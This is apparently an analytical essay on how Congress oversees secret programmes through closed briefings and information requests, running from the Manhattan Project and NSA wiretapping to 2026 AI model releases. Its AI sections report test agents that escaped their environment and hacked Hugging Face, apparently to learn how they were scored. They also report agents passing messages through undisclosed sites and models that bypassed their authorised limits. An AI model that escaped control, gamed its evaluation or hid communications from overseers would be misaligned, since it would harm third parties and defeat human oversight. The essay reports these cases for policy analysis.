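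The Senate meeting was just as secret. The reporter Catie Edmondson recounts in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that one senator was phoned an hour beforehand and told not to let his staff know where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoirs that he had never heard of nuclear fission before that day. Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production", and Edmondson found no questions about it in the record of the floor debates. The historian Barton Bernstein has attacked her newspaper article about the episode for errors and for presenting long-known facts as discoveries, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024). However, her account of the leaders' role agrees with Groves's.

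Nothing in these accounts suggests that the seven changed the project. By the time they heard about it in 1944, the government had already taken thousands of acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and moved out more than 1,000 residents to make room for a secret city. A leader who refused to support the project would have been proposing to abandon half-built plants during a war. The seven also could not judge what they were told, because they had no scientist of their own to ask. Bush later wrote that Congress had put billions into the bomb because its leaders trusted Stimson and other members trusted those leaders.

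The War Department had more trouble with a congressman it had not briefed. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), written by Stimson's deputy, describes the problem. By February 1945 the project had cost $1.2 billion and employed about 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing about it from constituents. When officials asked a House subcommittee for permission to move more money into the project, they declined to answer several questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

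Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, had demanded a visit a year earlier, but Patterson had talked him out of it. Now Engel threatened to call for an investigation unless he learned more. The House was due to debate the spending bill that Wednesday, so Patterson asked Stimson to decide by Tuesday night whether to show Engel a rough breakdown of costs for land, housing and roads. Patterson expected the breakdown to satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also proposed that congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion and reliability" to tour the two main plants.

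Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited Oak Ridge, after Truman became president. Groves wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, though Edmondson cautions in Statecraft's interview that some of what Groves said should be treated with skepticism.

Engel had some leverage because he sat on a relevant subcommittee, a vote was two or three days away, and he had never agreed to keep quiet. In the model's terms, a public row over the bill would have been a large L, while a table of road and housing costs was a very small part of B, so the department had good reason to offer him the table. But his pressure affected only what he got to see, and he asked about things a layman could check. No legislator in these accounts questions whether to build the bomb or how to use it.

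### The surveillance briefings

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some communications of people in the United States without a warrant. The White House told only a few congressional leaders. The law probably did not allow so narrow a briefing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Dennis Blair, director of national intelligence under President Obama, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the programme was not a covert action and that the Gang of Eight limits should not have applied.

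Vice President Dick Cheney briefed Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on 17 July 2003. Talking Points Memo reported that Rockefeller could not discuss the briefing with his staff or even with other senators on the committee. He wrote to Cheney the same day, by hand because he could not show the letter to a typist, and kept a sealed copy. He wrote that the programme raised "profound oversight issues" and that, as "neither a technician nor an attorney", he could not fully evaluate it without advice, let alone endorse it.

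The journalist James Risen, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied. The programme continued. UPI (2005) reported that Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the press had revealed the surveillance and Bush had begun to defend it.

Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, was unsympathetic. In a statement carried by The Washington Times (2005), he said that a senator has "significant tools" for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". He had a point, because Rockefeller could have gone back to Cheney, asked for a meeting with Bush or pressed the other leaders who knew. But to restrict the programme's funding, Rockefeller would have needed votes from a Republican-majority committee, most of whose members did not know it existed.

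Cheney later used the briefings to defend the programme. In The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*, he says that the leaders raised no objection when he first told them, and suggests that Rockefeller wrote the letter only to protect himself. Rockefeller could produce his letter as evidence that he had objected, but a leader who had objected only in conversation would have had no way to prove it.

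This happened with a White House meeting on 10 March 2004. The Justice Department had decided that part of the programme had no adequate legal basis and refused to certify it. With the current authorisation about to run out, Cheney and other officials called in the congressional leaders. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, testified in 2007 that the leaders had agreed the programme should continue. Rockefeller and Nancy Pelosi, who had both attended, disputed his account.

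Bush renewed the programme the next day without the Justice Department's approval. He agreed to change it after senior department officials and the FBI director prepared to resign. Those officials knew the programme in detail, had lawyers who had studied it for months, and could do Bush serious harm within a day. The legislators had none of these advantages, and Gonzales could still cite their supposed agreement three years later.

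The law on covert action now requires the president to record which members received a notification and on what date, but not what they answered, so the two sides could have the same argument again.

### What the secrecy protects, and what it costs

Critics of these briefings can accept that secrecy is sometimes useful. Hostages may die if news of a rescue gets out, and a president who must tell either two full committees or nobody may well tell nobody, as Carter did. Germany and Japan never learned of the atomic bomb project, and the Soviet spies who did got their information from inside it.

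Defenders of the procedure also say that members have more influence than the surveillance case suggests. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led the House Intelligence Committee, dismissed the idea that a briefed member can do nothing, saying he had complained to President Bush at least once and got a policy changed. *Time* reported in 2004 that Pelosi had protested strongly to the White House about a CIA plan to influence the coming elections in Iraq, and that the administration scaled the plan back after objections from Congress. Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* a year later that a covert effort had gone ahead by other means, but the White House disputed his report.

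It is hard to know how typical these cases are. An objection that stops an operation usually stays as secret as the operation, so the public record probably undercounts successful objections. The secrecy also lets any former member claim to have stopped an operation, or protested one, with no record to check. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service could not even establish whether presidents had used limited notices only for covert actions, or whether the eight leaders had ever decided to inform the full committees.

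Hoekstra's example suggests that a private objection is most likely to work when it comes from a member of the president's party whose goodwill the president needs on other matters, as Bush needed Hoekstra's. A member of the opposition has less to offer in private and depends more on allies, publicity and control of money, all of which a secret briefing restricts.

Briefing members without their staff makes this worse. The scientist Vannevar Bush argued in 1949 that a congressman need not be a specialist, because successful politicians are good at judging whom to trust. That is a reasonable way to choose between two experts who disagree, but in a closed briefing the member usually hears only from people who want the plan to go ahead. A cleared engineer or lawyer on the member's own staff would be one more person who could leak, but might also be the only one in the room with both the knowledge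 and the independence to find a flaw.

Members who raise no objection at the time may also be reluctant to investigate later, since any inquiry would cover what they knew and when. The president gains politically from briefing them even if he never intends to take their advice.

### When officials cannot explain the technology either

Rayburn did not understand nuclear physics, but Bush could explain it to him. With AI, the officials giving the briefing may not be able to explain what they are describing. Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, builds on this difference in *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security agencies are a black box to the public and most legislators because their work is secret. When those agencies use machine learning, they put a second black box inside the first, since even the people who built a system often cannot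 explain why it produced a particular result.

Deeks asks whether democratic government can still ensure that secret decisions are lawful, competent and open to challenge. Committees, courts and inspectors general all depend on someone inside the government who can give reasons for a decision. A lawyer can ask an analyst why they recommended a target, but if a model recommended it, the analyst may know only that the model did well in tests.

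Suppose officials tell the Gang of Eight that an AI system will choose which foreign computers to disable in a covert operation. A member asks how the system avoids hospitals, and the officials answer that it made the right choice in 99 per cent of trials. At that rate, it would make about 100 wrong choices in 10,000. To judge the officials' answer, the member would need to know who designed the trials, whether they resembled the target country's networks and how serious the errors were. A member without technical staff may not think to ask these questions, and cannot research the answers afterwards.

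Deeks's main proposal for Congress is a framework statute for high-risk uses of AI in national security, borrowing from the covert action law. The statute would define the uses that need special care, require senior approval and make the executive notify Congress. She also wants more technical expertise among legislators' staff and among the executive's own lawyers and watchdogs. Because she doubts that the usual overseers are enough, she looks to pressure from technology companies and from allied governments that share intelligence and operations with the United States.

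The covert action law is a useful starting point because it makes a president put a decision in writing before acting. Lawmakers who copied all of it would also copy the restricted briefings, and members who could not take notes on a wiretapping programme would be no better able to assess an AI model under the same limits. The proposal for expert staff therefore matters at least as much as the duty to notify. The statute's rules on later changes would also need revising. They require the president to consider risks to life, significant spending and diplomatic damage, among other things, but do not mention changes in technology, so an agency might replace one AI model with a much more capable one without having to tell anyone.

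The inner box may be less opaque than Deeks's image implies. Legislators have long relied on test results for aircraft and weapons they could not have designed, and they can do the same for AI if they trust the testers. Independent tests would address much of her concern about competence but less of her concern about reasons, because a good average record does not explain why a system chose a particular target.

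Her framework covers AI that government agencies use. It would not normally cover a model that only its developer is running, however dangerous the model.

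## Private briefings on new AI models and the release decisions that followed

No law requires AI companies to tell Congress about new models, so private briefings happen only when a company wants to give one or a legislator arranges one. Whoever arranges the briefing largely chooses the speakers and the subject. In the summer and autumn of 2026, senators attended several of these briefings while companies were still deciding what to release, and some companies later paused training or held models back. The public record gives little reason to think the briefings caused these decisions, though for some decisions it is too incomplete to rule that out.

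### The Senate's closed sessions in 2023

The Senate began holding closed briefings on AI in 2023, when Chuck Schumer was majority leader. About 70 senators attended a classified session on 11 July 2023 with officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. The speakers included Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence. Because the session was classified, senators could not repeat the details.

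Schumer also held nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where senators heard from executives, civil rights groups, unions and academics. Prominent technology executives attended on 13 September. AP's *Tech titans have 'a very civilized discussion' with senators on artificial intelligence* reported that they discussed how to pass a bipartisan law within a year that would encourage AI while limiting its biggest risks. The forums dealt with legislation rather than particular models, so no release depended on them. They led to a policy roadmap for committees to consider, which Schumer issued with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich.

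Senators also met executives one at a time. At a public hearing in September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, recalled a conversation in his office with OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said Altman had described a less advanced version of his technology and assured him that safeguards and red teams (people who attack a system to find its flaws) would prevent the dangers. Blumenthal then complained that AI companies are "cutting corners" (Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*).

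Altman's assurance was a much weaker check on OpenAI than NASA's written promise of 1984 was on NASA, because committees could compare that promise with the agency's accounts. Altman's assurance, at least as Blumenthal recalled it, included no date or measurable standard, so Blumenthal could later object that companies had fallen short but could not point to a specific promise that OpenAI had broken.

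### The Hugging Face breach and Altman's visit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. They also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs, according to CNA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* reported OpenAI's disclosure that nobody had instructed the models to break into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test scored them.

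OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. The same day, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that Altman would come to Washington the following week to brief officials and lawmakers on the company's next family of models. Lehane expected part of the meetings to cover how the models would change work. He also wanted a review process that would get leading models to cybersecurity specialists, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* that Altman would push for quick approval of the new model. His visit would fall in the last days before 1 August, when the administration was due to finish its review framework.

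Semafor reported that Altman planned to see Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), his main topic with the administration was Astra, which was then unreleased. On Wednesday 29 July he also met senators Raphael Warnock, a Democrat from Georgia, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) reports that he met Jon Husted, Ohio's other Republican senator, as well.

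Altman said he had discussed the break-in "a little bit" with the senators but that it had not been the focus. Public accounts do not describe what he told them about the new models' abilities. He and the senators may also have discussed a huge data centre project in southern Ohio, in which OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia reportedly plan to take part.

Mark Warner was the best placed of the senators on Altman's list. He belongs to the Gang of Eight as vice-chair of the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA, and the NSA's director decides which models count as covered under the president's order. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Warner had invited both Altman and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, but that his spokesperson would not say what they would discuss. On 29 July Warner's office still described the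 meeting with Altman as upcoming, and it is unclear whether it took place.

OpenAI launched Astra 36 days after the Wednesday meetings and changed both its safeguards and the launch plan in between, so a senator who objected that week would have been in time to influence the release. But none of the four senators is known to have asked for a delay, a smaller group of early users or a particular safeguard.

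The senators also met Altman before outsiders had worked out how far the breach went. METR's report came out four weeks later. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the second week of September, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten more previously undisclosed sites to pass messages. Altman may not have known all of this in July, but a senator who relied on the company's early account would have underestimated the incident.

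### The Sanders briefing and Schumer's demand

Bernie Sanders left the companies out of his briefing, a private one-hour session for senators of both parties on 16 September. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, first reported the plan. Sanders invited three speakers:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known critics of the direction AI is taking
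- Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which argues for more caution
- Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach

Hinton briefed members of Congress at Sanders's invitation, according to an NBC report cited in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's article *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. He said perhaps only a year remained to put safeguards in place before people lost control of AI, and he called for a slowdown because AI systems had begun to design better AI systems. Sanders said members increasingly felt the matter was urgent. It is unclear how many senators attended.

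Some of this was already public, since Sanders had livestreamed a 75-minute panel in April with Tegmark and three other experts, two of them based in China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) quotes his complaint at the panel that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. The private format in September may have drawn senators who would not have joined Sanders on camera. It also let them question Cotra about the breach without an OpenAI executive present.

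No company attended the session, so senators could not raise objections with one there. OpenAI was still planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model, in October. A senator who left the session worried could have raised that release with OpenAI only by knowing about the plan and approaching the company separately.

On 14 September, Schumer demanded a briefing from the government on how officials test frontier models before deployment, keep advanced chips out of China and would protect hospitals, power grids and election systems from AI-enabled attacks. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a staff report on the news site Fingerlakes1.com, noted that his statement gave no date and did not identify the officials who would attend. It is unclear whether the administration ever agreed. Three weeks later, the testing framework was still unpublished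 and two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

When Schumer held his classified briefing in July 2023, he was majority leader and a fellow Democrat was president. In 2026 he had neither advantage, and the Democrats may choose a different leader for the new Congress.

Full answers to Schumer's questions would have come too late for Astra, which OpenAI had launched eleven days before he asked, but senators could still have used the session to press for changes in how the administration reviews the next model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the framework in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026), while five Democratic senators, including Warner, had to write to the administration for details.

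### Closed sessions or open hearings

Closed sessions have advantages when the subject is an unreleased model. A company can describe abilities and launch dates that it would never reveal to competitors, and it may admit to failures that it would play down in a public hearing. Some details are dangerous to make public, such as how a model got into another company's computers, and the government's cyber tests are classified. Senators can also ask basic questions without worrying about how they look on television.

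A private objection also lets a company change its plans quietly. A chief executive who hears one five weeks before an unannounced launch can move the date. By contrast, when senators wrote to the Pentagon and Anthropic in February, the press was already covering the ultimatum, so neither side could back down unnoticed.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which rates countries' AI policies, argue for public hearings in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). In June 2023 they and the youth organisation Encode Justice asked Schumer to open his meetings to the public and release the briefing materials. He kept the forums closed, and the Senate has published no comprehensive record of them.

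They object that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while the press and the public could not test the executives' claims. They also want to hear from people who are seldom included in such meetings, including workers, parents and anyone harmed by a badly designed system. They say the forums' report focused on new funding, included little about guardrails and mentioned data centres once. They answer the national security argument by pointing out that the 9/11 Commission, before which Rotenberg testified, held public hearings even though it dealt with terrorism.

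Hickok and Rotenberg also think the secrecy helped defeat bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk systems and personal data. They argue that without public hearings, few people understood the proposals or why they mattered. I find this part of their case weaker, or at least I find the effect of secrecy hard to separate from that of ordinary partisan deadlock. Congress did hold public hearings on AI in 2023, including one at which Hickok testified, and those did not produce a law either. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from the negotiations.

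Their point about testing claims is much stronger, and the Hugging Face breach supports it. Outside researchers added a lot to OpenAI's first account once they could study the evidence. No such researcher would have been in a private meeting with Altman to correct him.

Closed sessions can also let an executive avoid questions altogether. Huang declined to testify at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026 and later attended a private dinner with Republican senators. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that he could not find "even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public". Neither the public nor the committee's Democrats got answers from him. House Speaker Mike Johnson wants Congress to meet with the top AI executives and said he had raised the idea with Trump, according to The Straits Times. Such a meeting would run the same risk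 if only company heads attended.

Security is a good reason to close the part of a session that covers attack methods or classified tests, but not to hide who attended, what safeguards the company promised or whether a senator objected. Senators could publish those facts once the model is out, which would make it harder for a company to drop a promise like the one Altman gave Blumenthal.

### The decisions that followed

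Six decisions between August and November 2026 might show whether lawmakers had any effect. OpenAI made four of them.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level on its own scale. It also stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

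OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, at first for a limited set of organisations. The version for the general public refuses advanced cyber requests. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman stressed that the administration's pre-launch review of the model was voluntary but added, "we of course did it".

Later that month OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to an incident on 20 September, but the Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its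 authorised limits in internal tests.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disclosed on 15 September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He did so while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes it once as a delay to a model's release and once as a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Those are different decisions, since a company that has not started pretraining has no model to release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

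| Decision | Stated cause | Earlier contact with lawmakers | Recorded objection | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, announced 18 August | Tighter controls after the Hugging Face breach | Altman's July meetings | Sanders's letter of 10 August | The breach; tests of Astra's cyber abilities |
| OpenAI restricts the launch of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Critical cyber capability | Altman's July meetings | None known on the launch terms | OpenAI's own risk rules; the government's review |
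| Meta delays Muse, disclosed 15 September | Safety and security concerns | None known | Sanders's letter, also addressed to Zuckerberg | Ordinary development problems; public alarm |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, by 25 September | Agents that got around their limits | None known on these incidents | Josh Hawley's criticism of OpenAI over the July breach | The new incident; fear of government action |
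| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Results of internal tests | None known on this model | None known on this model | Legal liability; a postponed share offering |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, announced 30 November | Better safety guardrails | None known on this model | Sanders's letter, sixteen weeks earlier | The election result; OpenAI's delays; a completed share offering |

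Money may have played a part in the later decisions. In September Altman said that OpenAI would delay its public offering until 2027 because of safety concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. But The American Bazaar had already mentioned reports in July that the company was leaning towards 2027, so safety may not have been the only reason. With the offering delayed, OpenAI had less need to impress investors with a new model in October. Anthropic had gone public two weeks before it announced its delay, so the news could no longer hurt its offering.

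David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, suggested another motive. He wrote that the companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Sacks opposes the regulation Altman and Amodei were asking for, so he had reason to play down their concern for safety. But a company could easily be concerned about both safety and liability.

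Pressure from the executive branch is a more plausible explanation for some decisions than for others. After the breach, Trump said his administration was "looking at controls", and officials reviewed Astra before its launch. But by 14 September he was calling the danger of an AI takeover a hoax and rejecting calls to slow down. The White House is therefore unlikely to have prompted the broad pause later that month, unless the probing of government websites had privately alarmed officials.

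### Whether a lawmaker made the difference

The timing of a decision soon after a lawmaker's objection is weak evidence that the objection caused it, because lawmakers criticised AI companies so often in these months that almost any decision would have followed one. Sanders wrote to the companies on 10 August. By the second week of September Hawley had called OpenAI's conduct in the breach "reckless", as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. Schumer made his demand a few days later.

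To credit a lawmaker with a release decision, we would want a specific, dated request made while the company could still change its plans. The company would then have to do what the lawmaker asked, preferably including something its own tests and rules did not already require. The best evidence would be an internal memo or a witness from the company showing that the request changed someone's mind.

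The limited release of GPT-5.6 in June comes close to this standard, but the request to limit it came from the executive. Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). Two days later OpenAI announced customer vetting, which *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) attributed to a request from the administration. Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not detail them, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026).

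Altman had also planned meetings with congressional leaders and committee members of both parties on 3 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Heads to Capitol Hill, White House for Meetings* (2026). The administration's request is a much better explanation for the restrictions on GPT-5.6 than pressure from lawmakers, though someone who looked only for earlier contact with lawmakers might have credited them.

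The rival explanations affect how likely it is that a lawmaker's objection caused a pause. Let a be the chance that a company would pause without an objection, and b the chance that it would pause with one. If an objection never makes a pause less likely, the chance that a pause that followed an objection was caused by it is (b − a) / b.

Suppose a company has a 90 per cent chance of pausing after a serious breach, and a senator's letter raises that to 95 per cent. If it does pause, the chance that the letter made the difference is 5/95, or about 5 per cent. If the company has had no incident, and an objection raises its chance of pausing from 20 to 60 per cent, the same calculation gives 40/60, or about 67 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they are a reason to look for a lawmaker's influence in decisions that the company had little other reason to make. All six decisions in the table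 came after a summer of incidents and warnings, and most had an obvious internal cause.

The best-documented objection came before OpenAI's August pause. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, Sanders (2026) accused their companies of losing control of the technology and cited OpenAI's July breach. His office named the file "AI Pause Letter". OpenAI announced the pause eight days after the letter.

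But OpenAI had already restricted internal work on Astra by 7 August, three days before Sanders wrote the letter. The two-week training pause also began before the letter if it was over by the time OpenAI announced it. All three companies that received the letter eventually delayed something. The letter may have caused these delays, or the companies may all have been reacting to the same incidents and public alarm.

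Altman's July meetings were most likely to affect the restricted launch of Astra, because he had come to Washington to discuss OpenAI's next models and the launch was still weeks away. However, OpenAI's own rules called for stronger safeguards at the critical level, and the company restricted cyber abilities, where it had found the danger. To credit Warnock, Moreno, Husted or Warner with the restrictions, we would need evidence that one of them had asked for a condition these rules did not already require.

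A private objection could succeed without becoming public, as some objections to covert actions probably have. Companies may prefer not to admit that a senator changed their plans, and a senator may have promised discretion. But these meetings were not classified, and a senator who had won a delay would have had good reason to tell voters before the November elections. Altman was also willing to acknowledge the administration's influence on GPT-5.6.

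Lawmakers may have had a more general effect if companies slowed down because they expected tougher laws. This is most plausible for Anthropic's delay, which came four weeks after the Democrats won both chambers. Amodei announced it in an essay that urged Congress to let the government halt dangerous models and to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. But Anthropic had wanted more regulation long before the election, so the delay can be explained without fear of Congress. Amodei may have hoped that a voluntary sacrifice would persuade lawmakers to impose similar limits on his rivals, in which case the company was trying to influence Congress rather than responding to pressure from it.

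There isn't enough evidence in any of the six cases to credit a lawmaker with the outcome. OpenAI's internal records could change that for the August pause, especially if they show when the company decided to pause and whether anyone mentioned Sanders's letter. Starting in January, the Democratic chairs of House committees with jurisdiction could subpoena those records.

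## Requesting information and making it public

Any member of Congress can write to an AI company or a federal agency to ask what it knows about a model. But many of the lawmakers who asked about frontier AI in 2026 were in the minority and could not follow their letters with a subpoena. Some of them found other ways to get information, and then had to consider how much of it they could lawfully publish.

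### Why a single member's letter can go unanswered

A request usually begins as a letter with a list of questions and a deadline, which the member's office often gives to the press the same day. A company that ignores the deadline breaks no law, and the member can do little except complain in public. The company's lawyers may also prefer silence, since competitors, regulators and people suing the company can read any reply that becomes public.

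A member of Congress who writes alone cannot compel a company to answer. Companies often reply anyway to keep on good terms with Congress, but they choose what to include. Lying in an investigation that a congressional committee has authorised is a federal crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001, but the wording of that law probably does not cover a reply to a single member, who may have no legal remedy if the answer is false.

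Agencies can ignore individual members too, and can cite a legal opinion when they do. In *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight of the Executive Branch* (2017), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on the law, concluded that the power to oversee the executive belongs to each chamber as a whole, which delegates it to committees and their chairs. Other members, including ranking members, have this power only if their chamber or a committee gives it to them. An agency may still choose to answer them, but it doesn't have to negotiate over documents as it would with a committee.

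Chuck Grassley, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected strongly, although the opinion took nothing away from him as a chair. He argued that every member votes on laws and spending and needs information to do so. The White House later assured him that it would try to answer individual members as well. Members do need the information, as Grassley said, but that need does not give them the power to compel anyone to provide it, and the opinion is stronger on that point.

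Congress can pass laws that let a committee's minority party request information without the chair's support. A 1928 law requires agencies to provide information requested by any seven members of what is now the House Oversight Committee, or any five members of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. It is unclear whether courts will enforce it. House Democrats sued under this law for records about President Trump's Washington hotel, and an appeals court let the case proceed in 2020. They dropped the case in 2023 before the Supreme Court could decide it.

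Kenneth Lowande's *Politicization and Responsiveness in Executive Agencies* (2019) examines how 13 agencies treated more than 24,000 requests that legislators made between 2007 and 2017. Agencies gave priority to policy requests from members of the majority party. In agencies with more political appointees, the advantage shifted towards members of the president's party. Those agencies also became less responsive to legislators in general, even when the request was only to help a constituent.

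Lowande's data end before the current disputes over AI, and an agency can reply promptly without revealing much. Still, his results suggest that Democrats who wrote to the White House about AI in 2026 were at a disadvantage both because they were in the minority and because the president was from the other party. In January they will no longer be in the minority, but the president will still be from the other party.

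### What a subpoena changes

A committee chair usually asks for documents or testimony first, then threatens a subpoena, and issues one only if the threat fails. If the recipient still refuses, the committee can ask its chamber to vote for contempt of Congress, a crime that carries up to a year in prison. The Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. It generally declines when the president has claimed executive privilege and instructed an official to withhold the information. Executive privilege is the president's right to keep some communications confidential, and companies cannot claim it.

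Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's recent dispute with the Senate Banking Committee followed this pattern as far as the threat to compel testimony. His department licenses chip exports, and the committee wanted to ask him how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China. He had agreed to a public hearing on 10 December, but on 1 December Republican senators announced that he had backed out. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was prepared to compel him to appear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frustration mounts on Capitol Hill* (2026).

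Lutnick first offered to answer questions in a closed session on 17 December. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, told him to testify publicly and under oath or resign, and by that night Lutnick had agreed to a public hearing. CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* reports that on 3 December the committee approved Tillis's motion to subpoena Lutnick if he does not appear.

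The senators secured a public hearing with Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, in about two days. They had the votes for a subpoena, and several of the loudest critics belonged to the president's party, so p in the earlier model was high. But the subpoena threat may not have been the only cause. Lutnick was also under heavy public criticism, and Trump said Lutnick wanted to testify. Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony* cites a Semafor report that the White House had first told Lutnick he could not appear, a claim the White House denied.

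### Requests about the August review and chip licences

Five Democratic senators had much less success when they asked about the administration's review of new AI models. On 3 August Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to senior officials to ask when and how the administration limits access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

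According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. If a foreign company fears that the US government may suddenly cut off its access to an American model, it may prefer a Chinese open-weight model that nobody can switch off. This argument should have appealed to an administration that wants American AI to dominate. The senators, none of whom chaired a committee, also offered to work with the administration on a law.

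Their deadline passed at the start of September, and the review's terms remained unpublished. They were still unpublished a week after the October letter, reported by Gold, about the industry's influence. Officials may have answered some of these questions in private, but the five senators had asked for an unclassified response.

Josh Hawley was better placed to press a company for answers because his party, the Republicans, could authorise subpoenas in the Senate until January. In September he opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

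The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give information on export licences, including those for chips, to a committee with jurisdiction if its chair or ranking member (the senior minority member) requests it. Lawmakers have no equivalent right to information about AI models.

The Commerce Department has not always respected this right. In *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023), a letter sent just after Michael McCaul became chair, the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained about the response to a November 2020 request for licensing data. According to the letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles the department's export licences, had sent one small batch of documents after six months and nothing since.

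Under McCaul, the committee eventually got more data and published it. The figures showed that BIS had approved more than $23 billion worth of licences to sell American technology to blacklisted companies in China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*. McCaul called the disclosure bipartisan.

Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, the ranking members of House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, used the same right in December 2025, just after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. In Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), they demanded the information the Commerce Department owed them about that decision. It is unclear what they received. The public did not see detailed records of the resulting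 licences until eleven months later, when the Republican chair of Meeks's committee released them.

### When a letter becomes coercion

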